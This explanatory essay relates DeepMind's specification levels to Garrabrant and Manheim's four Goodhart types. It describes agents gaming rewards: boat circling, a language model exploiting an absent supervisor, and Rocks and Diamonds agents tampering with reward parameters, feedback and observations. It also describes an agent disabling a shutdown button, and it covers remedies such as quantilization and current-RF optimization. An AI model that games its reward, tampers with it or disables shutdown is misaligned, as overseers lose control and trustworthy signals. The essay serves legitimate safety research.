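# Krakovna and Kumar's Mapping of Specification Problems onto Variants of Goodhart's Law

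## Two classifications of AI failure, 2017 to 2019

In August 2019 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar published *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, a short online post that connects two lists of the ways an AI system can go wrong. One list, from DeepMind, sorts failures by the stage at which a system departs from what its designer wanted. The other, by Scott Garrabrant and David Manheim, sorts the ways in which a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises it, a family of effects known as Goodhart's Law. Krakovna and Kumar (2019) claim that mistakes in choosing an objective correspond to the effects Garrabrant called regressional and extremal, and that failures that appear only in the running system correspond to the effect he called causal. They hoped that if many safety problems share a structure, a fix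 for one might work for the whole class, including problems nobody has met yet.

### Reward functions and proxies

Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour. A designer picks a formula that scores the system's performance, and a training procedure makes repeated small adjustments to the system's internal settings to improve the score, a process called optimisation. When the system acts step by step in an environment, as a game player or a robot does, researchers call it an agent and the formula a reward function. The function awards points, and training pushes the agent toward whatever behaviour collects the most.

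The formula rarely captures everything the designer wants. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), written for policymakers, explains that the usual design of learning algorithms forces people to write down a simplified stand-in, or proxy. The designer of an image classifier wants correct labels on any picture, while the formula only counts mistakes on a fixed set of pictures. That proxy is a good one. The proxy in Amazon's tool for rating résumés was worse. Engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it gave high marks to applicants who resembled past hires. After several months, the engineers discovered that it was marking down phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

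Krakovna and Kumar write U* for the true objective, a score that represents what the designer wants, and U for the proxy that the system optimises.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

DeepMind's first attempt to sort failures along these lines was *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments built on grids of at most ten cells by ten. Each environment has two scoring functions. The agent receives the reward function, while a hidden performance function scores what the designers actually want. The paper calls a problem one of specification if the two functions differ, and one of robustness if they are identical but something else threatens the agent's performance, such as a change in its surroundings or an adversary. Krakovna was a co-author, as was Pedro Ortega, who wrote DeepMind's later framework.

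One of the grids has a supervisor who is present in half of the episodes. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. A yellow tile lies on the short route, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on it only if the supervisor is present. The hidden performance function deducts the 30 points either way, so an agent that maximises its reward will take the short route whenever the supervisor is absent. In a robustness grid, reward and performance agree, but the bridge over a lake of lava shifts by one cell between training and test. The two learning agents that Leike and colleagues tried became good at collecting visible reward but did badly on the hidden functions. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with the difference. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, kept the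 distinction between visible reward and hidden performance when they reran the grids with language models. On the supervisor grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden function.

In 2018 Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind published a broader framework with three branches: specification, robustness and assurance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses the same three in its briefs. In those briefs, specification means that a system's behaviour fits its designer's intentions, robustness means that the system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, and assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand it. Krakovna and Kumar's mapping concerns the specification branch.

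That branch has three levels, which Rudner and Toner illustrate with a robot that has to move a mug. The **ideal specification** is a hypothetical complete description of what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The **design specification** is what the designer actually builds in, such as a mathematical expression that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The **revealed specification** is what the robot does when it runs in the real world.

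Definitions of that last level differ slightly. Rudner and Toner equate it with the observed behaviour, whereas Krakovna and Kumar mean the objective one could infer from that behaviour. Their version makes all three levels the same kind of thing, so they can be compared, but behaviour is seldom enough to identify a single objective. A robot that always puts the mug on the nearest shelf may be optimising for that shelf or for the shortest movement of its arm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later DeepMind paper that labels the levels "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour", defines goals relative to an environment and acknowledges that the revealed objective is then not unique.

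According to Krakovna and Kumar, the 2018 framework sorts specification problems by which levels differ. A *design problem* is a difference between the ideal and the design specification. If the mug robot's formula covers only distance, speed and final position, the robot can slam the mug down in the right spot, break it and still get full marks. The fault is in the stated objective, which the robot has met. An *emergent problem* is a difference between the design and the revealed specification. If the robot could make its position sensor register the right shelf while the mug lay on the floor, its behaviour would no longer serve even the stated objective. Krakovna and Kumar call this tampering.

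The 2017 classification did not make that distinction. Leike and colleagues used the single category of reward gaming for both a boat that goes back and forth over one tile to collect points and an agent that puts a bucket over its head so that every tomato plant looks watered. With three levels, the two cases can be classified separately. The design–revealed gap is still broad, since an agent that has learned its task badly also behaves in ways its design does not describe, and the framework has a separate branch for robustness. Krakovna and Kumar later divided both gaps by adding a level inside each.

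### Goodhart's Law and Garrabrant's four mechanisms

Garrabrant and Manheim's classification builds on Goodhart's Law, which comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about Britain's experience of monetary management in a volume that grew out of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the volume in 1976, credits his paper with the first reference to what became Goodhart's Law. In its original wording, the law is that a statistical regularity people have observed "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. For example, a central bank may notice that spending moves with some measure of the money supply, try to steer spending by controlling that measure, and find that the two no longer move together.

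People have since extended Goodhart's law to school tests, hospital targets and much else. In December 2017 Garrabrant proposed that it lumps together at least four different mechanisms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized them briefly in *New paper*, a March 2018 announcement, with examples from basketball.

| Mechanism | How the proxy fails | Basketball example |
| --- | --- | --- |
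| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal | Height helps, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good |
| Extremal | Worlds where the proxy is extreme may differ from the ordinary worlds where people observed the correlation | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
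| Causal | The correlation does not run from proxy to goal, so raising the proxy directly leaves the goal where it was | Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people play well and takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Optimising the proxy gives others a reason to tie it to their own goals | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

In the other rows, height is the proxy and basketball skill is the goal. The causal example reverses these roles, because the person takes up basketball to become taller. Height contributes to skill, so the two correlate, but practice improves skill without increasing height.

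### The formal versions

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They acknowledge that nobody had formally laid out Goodhart's Law or its relatives, and that their categories do not match the original discussions. In their basic model, a system has a set of possible states, each with a true value U* and a proxy value U. A regulator, representing whoever is optimising, cannot see U* and so permits only states where U is at or above some threshold. They call raising this threshold selection pressure.

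In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise, U = U* + X. If U* and X are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then an option that scores U = 4 has an expected U* of 2, because on average each component supplies half of the score. The chance that its U* is 4 or more is about 0.2 percent. With a noisier proxy, where X has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the expected U* falls to 0.8. The expected U* still rises with U, so the highest-scoring option remains the best choice, even though its expected U* is lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the simplest of the effects and also the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure.

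In **extremal** Goodhart, more optimisation can do harm once the relationship between U and U* changes at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

The first is *model insufficiency*. The true relationship is the same everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version that is accurate only in the region where the data came from. They mention approximating a curve with a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms are small in the observed range. Their formula, U = U*(sᵢ) + U*′(sᵢ), reads most naturally as a linear approximation around an observed state sᵢ, though they do not define the second term. Suppose, for illustration, that U* = z − z²/100 and all observations have z between 0 and 5. The squared term never exceeds 0.25 there, so U = z looks like an excellent proxy. But U* peaks at 25 when z is 50, and at z = 100 it is back to zero while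 the proxy is 100. A better estimator could have avoided this error.

With a *change in regime*, the regulator may have learned the correct relationship for the observed region and still fail, because a different one holds elsewhere. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, the relationship between measured speed and storm damage changes above that speed. The formula is U* = U + x up to some boundary a, and U* = U + y beyond it. If x and y are constants, U* jumps once at the boundary and then rises in step with U again. That is milder than the verbal definition, which allows a fundamentally different relationship beyond the boundary.

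**Causal.** Selection picks among states as they are. A regulator can also intervene and change the system, and causal Goodhart effects arise only then. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, for instance, may build so many that they slow the wind and invalidate the model. This can happen to a regulator who understands the system perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant separate three places to intervene:

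- *A shared cause* of goal and proxy. A teacher drills pupils in general test-taking skills, which had made scores on two different tests move together. With that cause held at its maximum, only the leftover variation connects the two tests, and the correlation between them probably drops. Pupils may still be better off than before.
- *An intermediary* on the path from goal to proxy. If learning shows in homework and homework in grades, doing the pupils' homework for them cuts the link. U goes up, and U* need not move.
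- *The proxy itself*, which they call metric manipulation. The teacher changes the grades.

If a regulator misreads the causal structure and selects on the basis of that mistake, but does not intervene, the result is a regressional or extremal effect instead.

**Adversarial** effects require a second actor with its own goals, and the category can depend on who acts. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher altering grades is a causal case only if the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is an agent the regulator is trying to steer, the same act is adversarial.

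In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent knows which proxy the regulator will select on and acts first. The model of this case is named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that indicators used for decisions attract corruption. The regulator selects on the proxy U = U* + X, while the agent, whose goal is W, selects on W·X. The agent keeps states where W·X is high. In some of these, W and X are both strongly positive, and in others both are strongly negative. The regulator then keeps states with high U, which tend to have positive X, so the states that survive both rounds tend to have high W, as the agent intended. If X averages zero, W·X is uncorrelated with W until the regulator acts, so the agent's measure can look harmless beforehand.

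In a *cobra effect*, the regulator uses an incentive to add the proxy to the agent's goal, so the agent pursues W + U. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the normal version, the agent manipulates a cause of U that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was fixed, such as breeding. In the non-causal version, the agent leaves the causal structure unchanged but selects hard on U, which produces extremal effects or makes regressional ones worse.

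A reward function resembles the cobra bounty, since it gives an agent a reason to raise U. But the designer also uses the trained system to optimise, which would group the system with the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart by an action of the regulator, whereas in Krakovna and Kumar's summary of the category, the agent intervenes.

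## The 2019 mapping: errors in choosing the objective

Krakovna and Kumar wanted to combine the two classifications into one consistent picture of AI safety problems. They reasoned that a specification sets a system's incentives and that bad incentives are a form of Goodhart's Law, so DeepMind's specification branch should correspond to Garrabrant's four types. The branch's three levels matched those types only loosely. Regressional and extremal effects both fell between the ideal and design specifications, and the gap between the design and revealed specifications was too broad to show where causal effects come from. Krakovna and Kumar added two levels to fix this. The model specification separates regressional effects from extremal ones, and the implementation specification locates causal effects in the step from a stated objective to running code.

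| Level | What it is | Problem in the gap below it | Goodhart type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | A perfect description of the designer's wishes | Model design: finding a formalism that is workable but expressive enough | Regressional |
| Model | The best approximation of the ideal that the formalism can express | Proxy design: specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design | The objective the designer states | Tampering | Causal |
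| Implementation | The executable form, including agent and environment code | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | None for the gap as a whole |
| Revealed | The objective recovered from behaviour | | |

Adversarial Goodhart has no row. Krakovna and Kumar thought adversarial effects could occur anywhere from the ideal down to the implementation, because an adversary can exploit any difference between U and U*. The top two gaps contain mistakes in choosing an objective, which would do damage even if the system carried out its stated objective perfectly.

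### The best proxy a formalism allows

A formalism is the language the designer uses to write the objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this is usually a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Krakovna and Kumar hold everything except the rewards fixed, so the model specification is the reward function over those states that best captures what the designer wants. If the states record where every object in a room is but not whether it is cracked, no reward function over them can penalise cracks directly.

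Krakovna and Kumar argue that this gap is regressional. Let M* be the outcome that scores highest on U*, and M the outcome that scores highest on U. An agent that maximises U finds M, so it misses M* unless they are the same outcome. By selecting for U, the agent also selects for the difference between U and U*, which is the definition of regressional Goodhart.

But M and M* can differ in any of the Goodhart effects, including those Krakovna and Kumar call extremal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regressional type differs from the others in that its error is random noise unrelated to U*. The best expressible proxy need not have this kind of error, since its error is a fixed function of the situation and may well follow a pattern.

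Krakovna and Kumar also do not say over which situations the "best approximation" has to be close, and the choice can change the agent's behaviour. Take the curve from the previous section, U* = z − z²/100, which peaks at z = 50, and suppose the formalism allows only straight lines. Between z = 0 and z = 5, the least-squares line is roughly 0.95z + 0.04. It is very close to U* in that range, but an agent that maximises it will raise z without limit. Between z = 0 and z = 100, the least-squares line is flat, at about 16.7, so the agent has no reason to prefer one value of z to another.

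### A boat race and a vase

The gap between model and design arises when the formalism could have expressed a better objective than the one the designer wrote. U and U* agree under normal circumstances but diverge when something maximises U. Designers often try to make M* a maximum of U, and Krakovna and Kumar describe two ways this goes wrong. The scores below are invented to illustrate them.

| Case | Behaviour | U | U* |
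| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat race | Finishing the race | 10 | 10 |
| Boat race | Circling over the same reward blocks | 25 | 0 |
| Vase | Walking round the vase | 10 | 10 |
| Vase | Walking through the vase | 10 | 4 |

In the boat race, the designer wants the boat to follow the track, and the game gives points for hitting reward blocks. An agent can instead go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Finishing is a local maximum of U, so small changes, such as missing a block, only lower the score, and a designer who compares ordinary runs will see nothing wrong. The global maximum is elsewhere, at 25. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as extremal Goodhart due to a change in regime, because the designer wrote the reward for boats that follow the track and the agent no longer follows it.

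The case fits Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definition of regime change well, since points correlate with progress on the track but are unrelated to it in the circle. It fits the constant-offset version of their formula less well, because more circling could raise U from 25 to 50 while U* stayed at 0. The case could also be classed as model insufficiency, because the designer could have written a rule that covers both regions by counting only the first hit on each block as progress.

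A robot has to cross a room, and a vase is in its way. U rewards the robot for getting across, and breaking the vase doesn't change U. M* is still a global maximum of U, but Krakovna and Kumar point out that U has many more maxima than U*, and that most of them are bad. Suppose a room contains ten fragile objects and the robot can break or spare each one without changing U. Then 1,024 outcomes have the same U, and all ten objects survive in only one of them. Krakovna and Kumar call this problem extremal Goodhart due to model insufficiency.

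This description depends on an exact tie. If the robot lost a point for every step and the detour took two extra steps, it would score 8 for walking round the vase and 10 for walking through it. M* would then no longer be a global maximum of U, and the vase example would be more like the boat race. With the tie, the robot has no incentive either to hit the vase or to avoid it. This is milder than the selection pressure in Manheim and Garrabrant's account, which drives the system away from the region where the proxy is accurate.

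Both descriptions also assume that the agent finds the global maximum of U. Real learning agents improve step by step and may stop somewhere else, even when that maximum is in the right place. Grue_Slinky, a LessWrong user, made this point in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* with the example of an agent learning to navigate a room. If the agent walked out of bounds, the episode ended without penalty. Penalties inside the room were plentiful and rewards were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave quickly and end with a reward of zero.

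### Taking the proxy less literally

Krakovna and Kumar name quantilization, inverse reward design and impact measures as existing remedies for badly designed proxies. All three keep the agent from relying entirely on U.

In quantilization, the designer starts from a range of mostly safe behaviour, such as recorded human play, and ranks it by U. The agent then picks at random from, say, the top tenth instead of taking the single best option. If two out of 1,000 human players circled in the boat race, a maximiser choosing among those runs would circle every time, while a quantilizer drawing from the best 100 would circle 2 percent of the time. Drawing from the top tenth can make any behaviour at most ten times as common as it was among the humans. This also helps with the vase, provided that people rarely walk through vases.

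With inverse reward design, the agent treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the setting the designer had in mind. Several objectives may explain the same reward. For a boat that can only go forward, "points for each hit" and "points for the first hit on each block" lead to the same behaviour. In a new setting where the objectives lead to different behaviour, the agent can avoid plans that do badly under one of them. But the method assumes that the stated reward leads to good behaviour in the original setting. If the boat could already circle there, an agent relying on that assumption might conclude that the designer wanted it to circle.

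Impact measures add a term for preferences that the designer left out. The agent loses points for changing its surroundings, often compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A penalty of 3 points for a broken object would leave the robot with 7 for walking through the vase and 10 for walking round it. The penalty doesn't need to match the true loss of 6, because here it only has to break a tie. Choosing what to count as impact is harder, since a robot that does its job also changes things. An impact penalty also might hardly affect a circling boat, which changes very little.

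Krakovna and Kumar's hope that one fix could work for a whole class of problems is only partly justified for proxy design. Quantilization can reduce both specification gaming and side effects if the starting behaviour is safe, but impact measures are mainly useful for side effects.

### The boundary between regressional and extremal

Krakovna and Kumar were unsure that the model specification is the right dividing line. They acknowledged that a poorly chosen model specification could differ systematically from the ideal specification and so cause extremal effects.

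The original definitions give them good reason to worry. Manheim and Garrabrant classify an oversimplified measure as extremal Goodhart, even if the regulator chose it only because it was simpler. A designer whose formalism allows only straight lines makes the same mistake, but between the ideal and the model, where the mapping predicts a regressional effect.

The vase error can also fall in either gap. If the states of the decision process record whether the vase is broken and the designer forgot to penalise breaking it, the error lies between model and design. If the states leave that out, even the best expressible reward function may fail to penalise the breakage, and the error lies between ideal and model. The robot breaks the vase in both cases, so the gap shows what the designer needs to repair but does not determine the Goodhart type.

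In one of their lesser cases, Manheim and Garrabrant consider a goal that depends on both the metric and another cause that the regulator has ignored. If that cause varies in the same way as the error the regulator already expected, it only makes regressional Goodhart worse. If its distribution is different, they call the problem model insufficiency, and if it contains a nonlinearity, they call it a change in regime. Applied to the robot, this would make the type depend on where the vases are. If vases break equally often on all routes, they add noise to the score, but if they stand mostly on the fastest routes, they break more and more often as the robot gets faster, and the effect becomes extremal. On this reading, the type depends on how the error changes as U increases, not on the level at which somebody introduced it.

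### Does regressional Goodhart belong under the law?

Grue_Slinky doubted that the regressional type is Goodhart's Law. The objection first appeared in a list of half-developed ideas in *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019*, and *Some Comments* explains it with the basketball example. Suppose that height and skill are imperfectly correlated, but average skill keeps rising with height, even among the tallest players. A scout who selects on height will probably miss the best player. Yet height is no worse a guide among seven-footers than among shorter players, so the correlation has not collapsed. Grue_Slinky preferred to keep the law for failures that go beyond the "irreducible error" of an imperfect correlation, but conceded that the category could be justified if highly correlated variables diverge more at the extremes than people naively expect.

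This objection is awkward for Krakovna and Kumar's mapping. The model specification is by definition the best specification possible in its formalism, so its remaining error is irreducible unless the designer changes the formalism. Where that error is only noise, Grue_Slinky's narrower definition would leave the top gap without a Goodhart type.

Manheim replied mostly by pointing to other writing. He said that his earlier work had either conceded or addressed the points, and that his paper with Garrabrant had drawn a clearer connection to the way correlated variables diverge at the extremes. He also suggested that his later posts on selection (choosing among existing options) and control (acting on a system) might clarify how regressional and extremal effects differ. He did not argue directly that regressional effects satisfy the law's original wording.

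They may or may not meet the paper's own definition, a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, depending on the statistic used. With independent normal noise, the expected U* keeps rising with U even among the top scorers, but the correlation between U and U* is weaker in that group. Grue_Slinky had noticed that correlations usually drop over a restricted range, but did not think Garrabrant had this in mind.

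### When the error has a heavy tail

Garrabrant, who introduced the four types in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), considered the regressional type the most benign. That seems right when the noise is normally distributed, but results published between 2023 and 2025 show that its severity depends heavily on how the noise is distributed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same basic model, U = U* + X, and for most of their results assume that the error X is independent of U*. They keep only the options with the highest U and ask what happens to the correlation between U and U* as that group shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to about zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

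In their simplest case, U* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and X follows an exponential distribution. Once U passes a certain threshold, the expected U* stops rising. It levels off at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1, and near 0.5, no better than a random choice, if the error is very large. When U* and X are both normal, the correlation among the top scorers also goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

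The strong version appears when X follows a power law with a thicker tail than U* has. Power laws are heavy-tailed, so extreme values are much less rare than under a normal or exponential distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give rough limits on how selective one can safely be. When the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99, their rule for normal distributions allows selecting about one option in 50 billion. For heavy-tailed error, they warn against selecting a smaller share than the top 14 percent at that correlation, and selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A correlation measured on ordinary cases is therefore poor evidence that a proxy will stay reliable under strong optimisation.

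The reason is how a very high total is most likely to arise. With normal distributions, it most likely comes from a fairly high U* and a fairly high X, since an extreme value of either one alone is too improbable. With heavy tails, one enormous value is more likely than two large ones. If X is independent of U* and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the enormous value is nearly always X. As the threshold rises, the expected U* of the surviving options then falls back to the average over all options, and the benefit of selection disappears.

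Selecting on U still never does worse on average than choosing at random, provided that X is independent, because a higher U* always makes it easier for an option to clear the threshold. The harm in the strong version is the loss of earlier gains. How bad that is depends on what a random choice looks like. For a language model already trained on a large body of text, the loss might mean that the extra training brought no improvement, but for a system powerful enough to rearrange the world at random, it would be a catastrophe.

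Without independence, even that lower bound fails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which X averages zero and has the same variance at every value of U*, but has its thickest tail where U* is very negative. Selecting harder on U then drives the expected U* toward minus infinity. Making the error smaller does not always help either. Suppose U* is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and X is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when U* lies between −1 and 1 but is zero everywhere else. If X had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, independently of U*, the expected U* would grow without limit as the threshold rose. Here it approaches 1, because nearly all the options above the threshold are mediocre ones with large errors.

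It is a strong assumption that a reward function's error is independent of U*. In the invented boat scores, the error is 0 for finishing the race and 25 for circling, so it is largest where U* is lowest. The heavy-tail results are too optimistic for that kind of proxy, and the extremal category describes the danger better. The heavy-tail results matter more for the ideal–model gap, where they add a condition. A formalism that approximates the designer's wishes closely on average can still be dangerous to optimise if its rare errors are enormous.

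A theorem Cassidy Laidlaw published in 2025 suggests one way to limit the damage. It bounds the difference between proxy and true reward, given a minimum correlation between the two and a cap on how far the new behaviour departs from some reference behaviour. The cap uses chi-squared divergence, which grows very quickly when an outcome becomes many times more likely than it was under the reference behaviour. Developers more commonly use KL divergence to keep a language model close to its starting point, but it does not give the same protection against heavy-tailed error. Like quantilization, the method limits how much more likely any outcome can become, so it is probably most useful when the reference behaviour is already competent.

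## The 2019 mapping: tampering with the reward

Quantilization and divergence limits help when the stated objective is imperfect, but they assume that the running system scores the agent by that objective. That assumption can fail in the gap between the design and implementation specifications. A design might be "one point for each diamond delivered". The implementation consists of a program that counts diamonds in camera images and adds up the points, along with the code for the agent and its environment. If the agent can access any part of this, it may be able to collect points without delivering diamonds. Krakovna and Kumar attribute such tampering to flaws in the implementation, such as a bug that lets the agent overwrite its reward, and classify it as causal Goodhart.

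### The causal diagram

Krakovna and Kumar describe the structure of tampering as U* → U ← W, where each arrow points from a cause to its effect. U* is what the designer wants, and U is the agent's reward. The designer relies on the left arrow to raise U when the agent improves U*. W is something else that affects U and that the agent can change, so the agent can raise U through W without improving U*. Krakovna and Kumar also use W for an adversary's goal, but here it always means something the agent can change.

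Krakovna and Kumar give four examples of W: the parameters of the reward function, the feedback data from which a system learns what people want, the parameters that determine what the system observes, and the status of a shutdown button. The first three match the main topics of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019), which appeared in the same month. Everitt and Hutter call it tampering when an agent modifies the process that computes its reward, and reward gaming when it only exploits a mistake in that process. An agent that tampers changes its objective to fit the world, which is the reverse of what agents normally do.

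Krakovna and Kumar illustrate the diagram with Rocks and Diamonds, a small grid in which an agent moves objects to a goal area. In Everitt and Hutter's version, two tiles hold the reward parameters, which start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Standing on a tile flips its sign. The reward is:

U = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area)

The initial settings reflect what the user wants. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter for a wider audience, replaces the tiles with words that the agent can push around, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. By pushing the right word, the agent can change the reward to count rocks instead of diamonds.

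Suppose a grid contains three diamonds and eight rocks, and the scores count only what is in the goal area at the end. The numbers of diamonds and rocks are invented.

| Version | Behaviour | U | U* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either | Deliver the three diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| Words | Make the reward count rocks, then deliver eight rocks | 8 | 0 |
| Tiles | Make rocks worth +1, then deliver everything | 11 | −5 |

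Krakovna and Kumar define U* as the number of diamonds delivered, so it is zero in the second row. In the tile version the user dislikes rocks, so U* is 3 − 8 = −5. In both cases, changing the rule lowers U* only because the new rule then rewards the agent for doing something else. If an agent pushed the word and still delivered three diamonds, U* would still be 3.

When Garrabrant proposed the four types in 2017, he wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, since most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and those that did could easily avoid it. Rocks and Diamonds is a toy environment, but a standard learning agent that Everitt and colleagues trained in it soon discovered that tampering earned more reward. They thought that agents of the time could not do this kind of hacking in most environments. But they pointed to a real bug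 in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and that could in principle be used to rewrite the score.

Other versions of the grid show tampering with feedback and with observations. In one, the agent starts without knowing what the user wants and can ask either an expert, who answers correctly, or a "fool", who is happy with anything. If the user wants only diamonds, the agent can earn 3 points after asking the expert, or 11 after asking the fool and learning that rocks are good too. In another version, the agent and its reward function see only the nine squares around the agent. The agent can cover some of those squares with fake diamonds, like pictures taped in front of a camera, then walk to the goal area and collect points for diamonds that aren't there.

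The shutdown button is harder to fit into the diagram. Suppose someone would have switched the robot off after two diamonds, but the robot disables the button and delivers the third. U rises from 2 to 3, and so does U* if it only counts diamonds. If U* also includes the designer's ability to stop the robot, disabling the button lowers U* directly. Either way, disabling the button changes U*, but the diagram has no arrow from W to U*. Krakovna and Kumar don't work through this case, so it is unclear which reading they intended.

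Tampering also doesn't always require a flaw in the code. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it asks its user a leading question that will very likely get the answer "rocks". The program that turns answers into rewards works as intended. The mistake was to rely on answers the robot could influence, which looks more like a design fault than an implementation fault.

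### Removing the incentive

A designer could try to protect the reward program by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt and Hutter do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They prefer to change what the agent gains from tampering. Krakovna and Kumar likewise recommend removing the incentive by changing the causal graph, and they name approval-direction and counterfactual variables as ways to do this.

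An approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly, instead of the one that will bring the most reward later. An overseer who understands Rocks and Diamonds would give a low rating to pushing the reward word. The eight points the agent could collect afterwards wouldn't change that, because the overseer rates the action and not the reward that follows. The approach therefore depends on the overseer's judgement. Someone who didn't know what the word did might see nothing wrong with pushing it, and an agent that could influence the overseer before the rating would still have an incentive to do so.

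Counterfactual variables are useful when the agent can interfere with feedback. In the scheme Everitt and Hutter describe, the agent evaluates its plans using the feedback it would have received if it had followed some policy known to be safe. In the grid with the expert and the fool, the safe policy stays in the left half, where it can only meet the expert. The agent may explore the whole grid and talk to the fool, but it scores its plans by the expert's answers, so there is no longer an arrow from actual feedback to reward. Delivering three diamonds and eight rocks then earns −5 instead of 11, and the agent gains nothing by asking the fool. But the designer needs a safe policy and a model that can accurately predict what would have happened under it. Everitt and Hutter suggest training such a policy to reasonable but less than human competence in a sandboxed simulation.

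For tampering with the reward function, Everitt and colleagues recommend a simpler method called current-RF optimization. The agent can look up how the present reward function would score any outcome, and it compares plans by those scores. At the start, the function counts diamonds. The plan "push the word, then deliver eight rocks" therefore scores 0, even though it would bring in 8 points, and delivering three diamonds scores 3. When they tried a version of this in the grid, the standard agent collected more reward, but the new agent was much better at delivering diamonds.

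It has a weakness that depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the agent ignores how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has no reason to protect the present one. It may walk over a reward tile that is on the shortest route, and then start to pursue the opposite objective. If the agent takes that change into account, it will avoid the tile, but it also has a reason to stop the designer from correcting a mistake in the reward.

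These remedies make it harder to treat tampering purely as an implementation problem. With current-RF optimization, the agent can push the word as easily as before, so the flaw remains. The designer has changed the design by replacing the instruction "maximise the reward you receive" with "choose what the present reward function scores highest". Krakovna and Kumar's gap shows where the agent intervenes, but the designer may be able to fix the problem one level higher, in the design.

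### Causal or adversarial?

Whether tampering is causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification also depends on who is tampering, as it does with the teacher who alters grades. If an AI system is the designer's tool, its actions are the designer's actions, and flipping the reward tile is metric manipulation by a careless regulator, but flipping the tile is adversarial if the system is a second party.

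The cobra effect supports the second reading. The reward corresponds to the bounty, and a reward parameter that the designer never expected to change is the kind of overlooked cause that the agent manipulates. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the normal cobra effect is a form of causal Goodhart through metric manipulation. By their definitions, then, tampering can have a causal mechanism and still belong in the adversarial category, but Krakovna and Kumar's mapping records only the mechanism.

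There is a case for leaving it there. The cobra breeders had their own interests before anyone offered them a bounty, but the agent in Rocks and Diamonds has no earlier goal and isn't competing with the designer for anything. It does what its reward function rewards, including changing the function. "Adversarial" may suggest a conflict of interests that this agent is too simple to have. The word seems more apt for a more capable system, since a designer has to expect it to look for routes that nobody has thought of. Everitt and Hutter already treat the agent this way when they express doubts about locks and encryption.

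Krakovna and Kumar did not give adversarial Goodhart its own gap. One of them later recalled first placing it among the emergent problems, then deciding that this didn't seem right. The difficulty probably comes from their starting classification. The other three types are defined by how a proxy fails, but adversarial Goodhart is defined by who makes it fail, so it can overlap with any of them.

### Selection and control

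Krakovna and Kumar found some support for their mapping in a distinction Abram Demski had drawn shortly before. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argued that people use the word "optimisation" for two different things. A *selection* process can try many options, gets feedback on each, and only has to produce a good answer at the end. A typical example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly tries and compares possible solutions. A *control* process gets one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile follows a single path, every turn changes what it can do next, and by the time the full outcome is known, it is too late to take another path.

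Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls a game because it cannot take moves back, but it selects each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski had no precise definition of the distinction that covered every case and ended the post still somewhat confused about it.

According to Krakovna and Kumar, a selection process generates the design specification and a control process generates the revealed specification. Regressional and extremal effects matter more for selection, and causal effects matter more for control, so design problems are difficulties with selection and emergent problems are difficulties with control. This fits the case of a designer who compares several reward functions on paper and then runs a robot with one of them.

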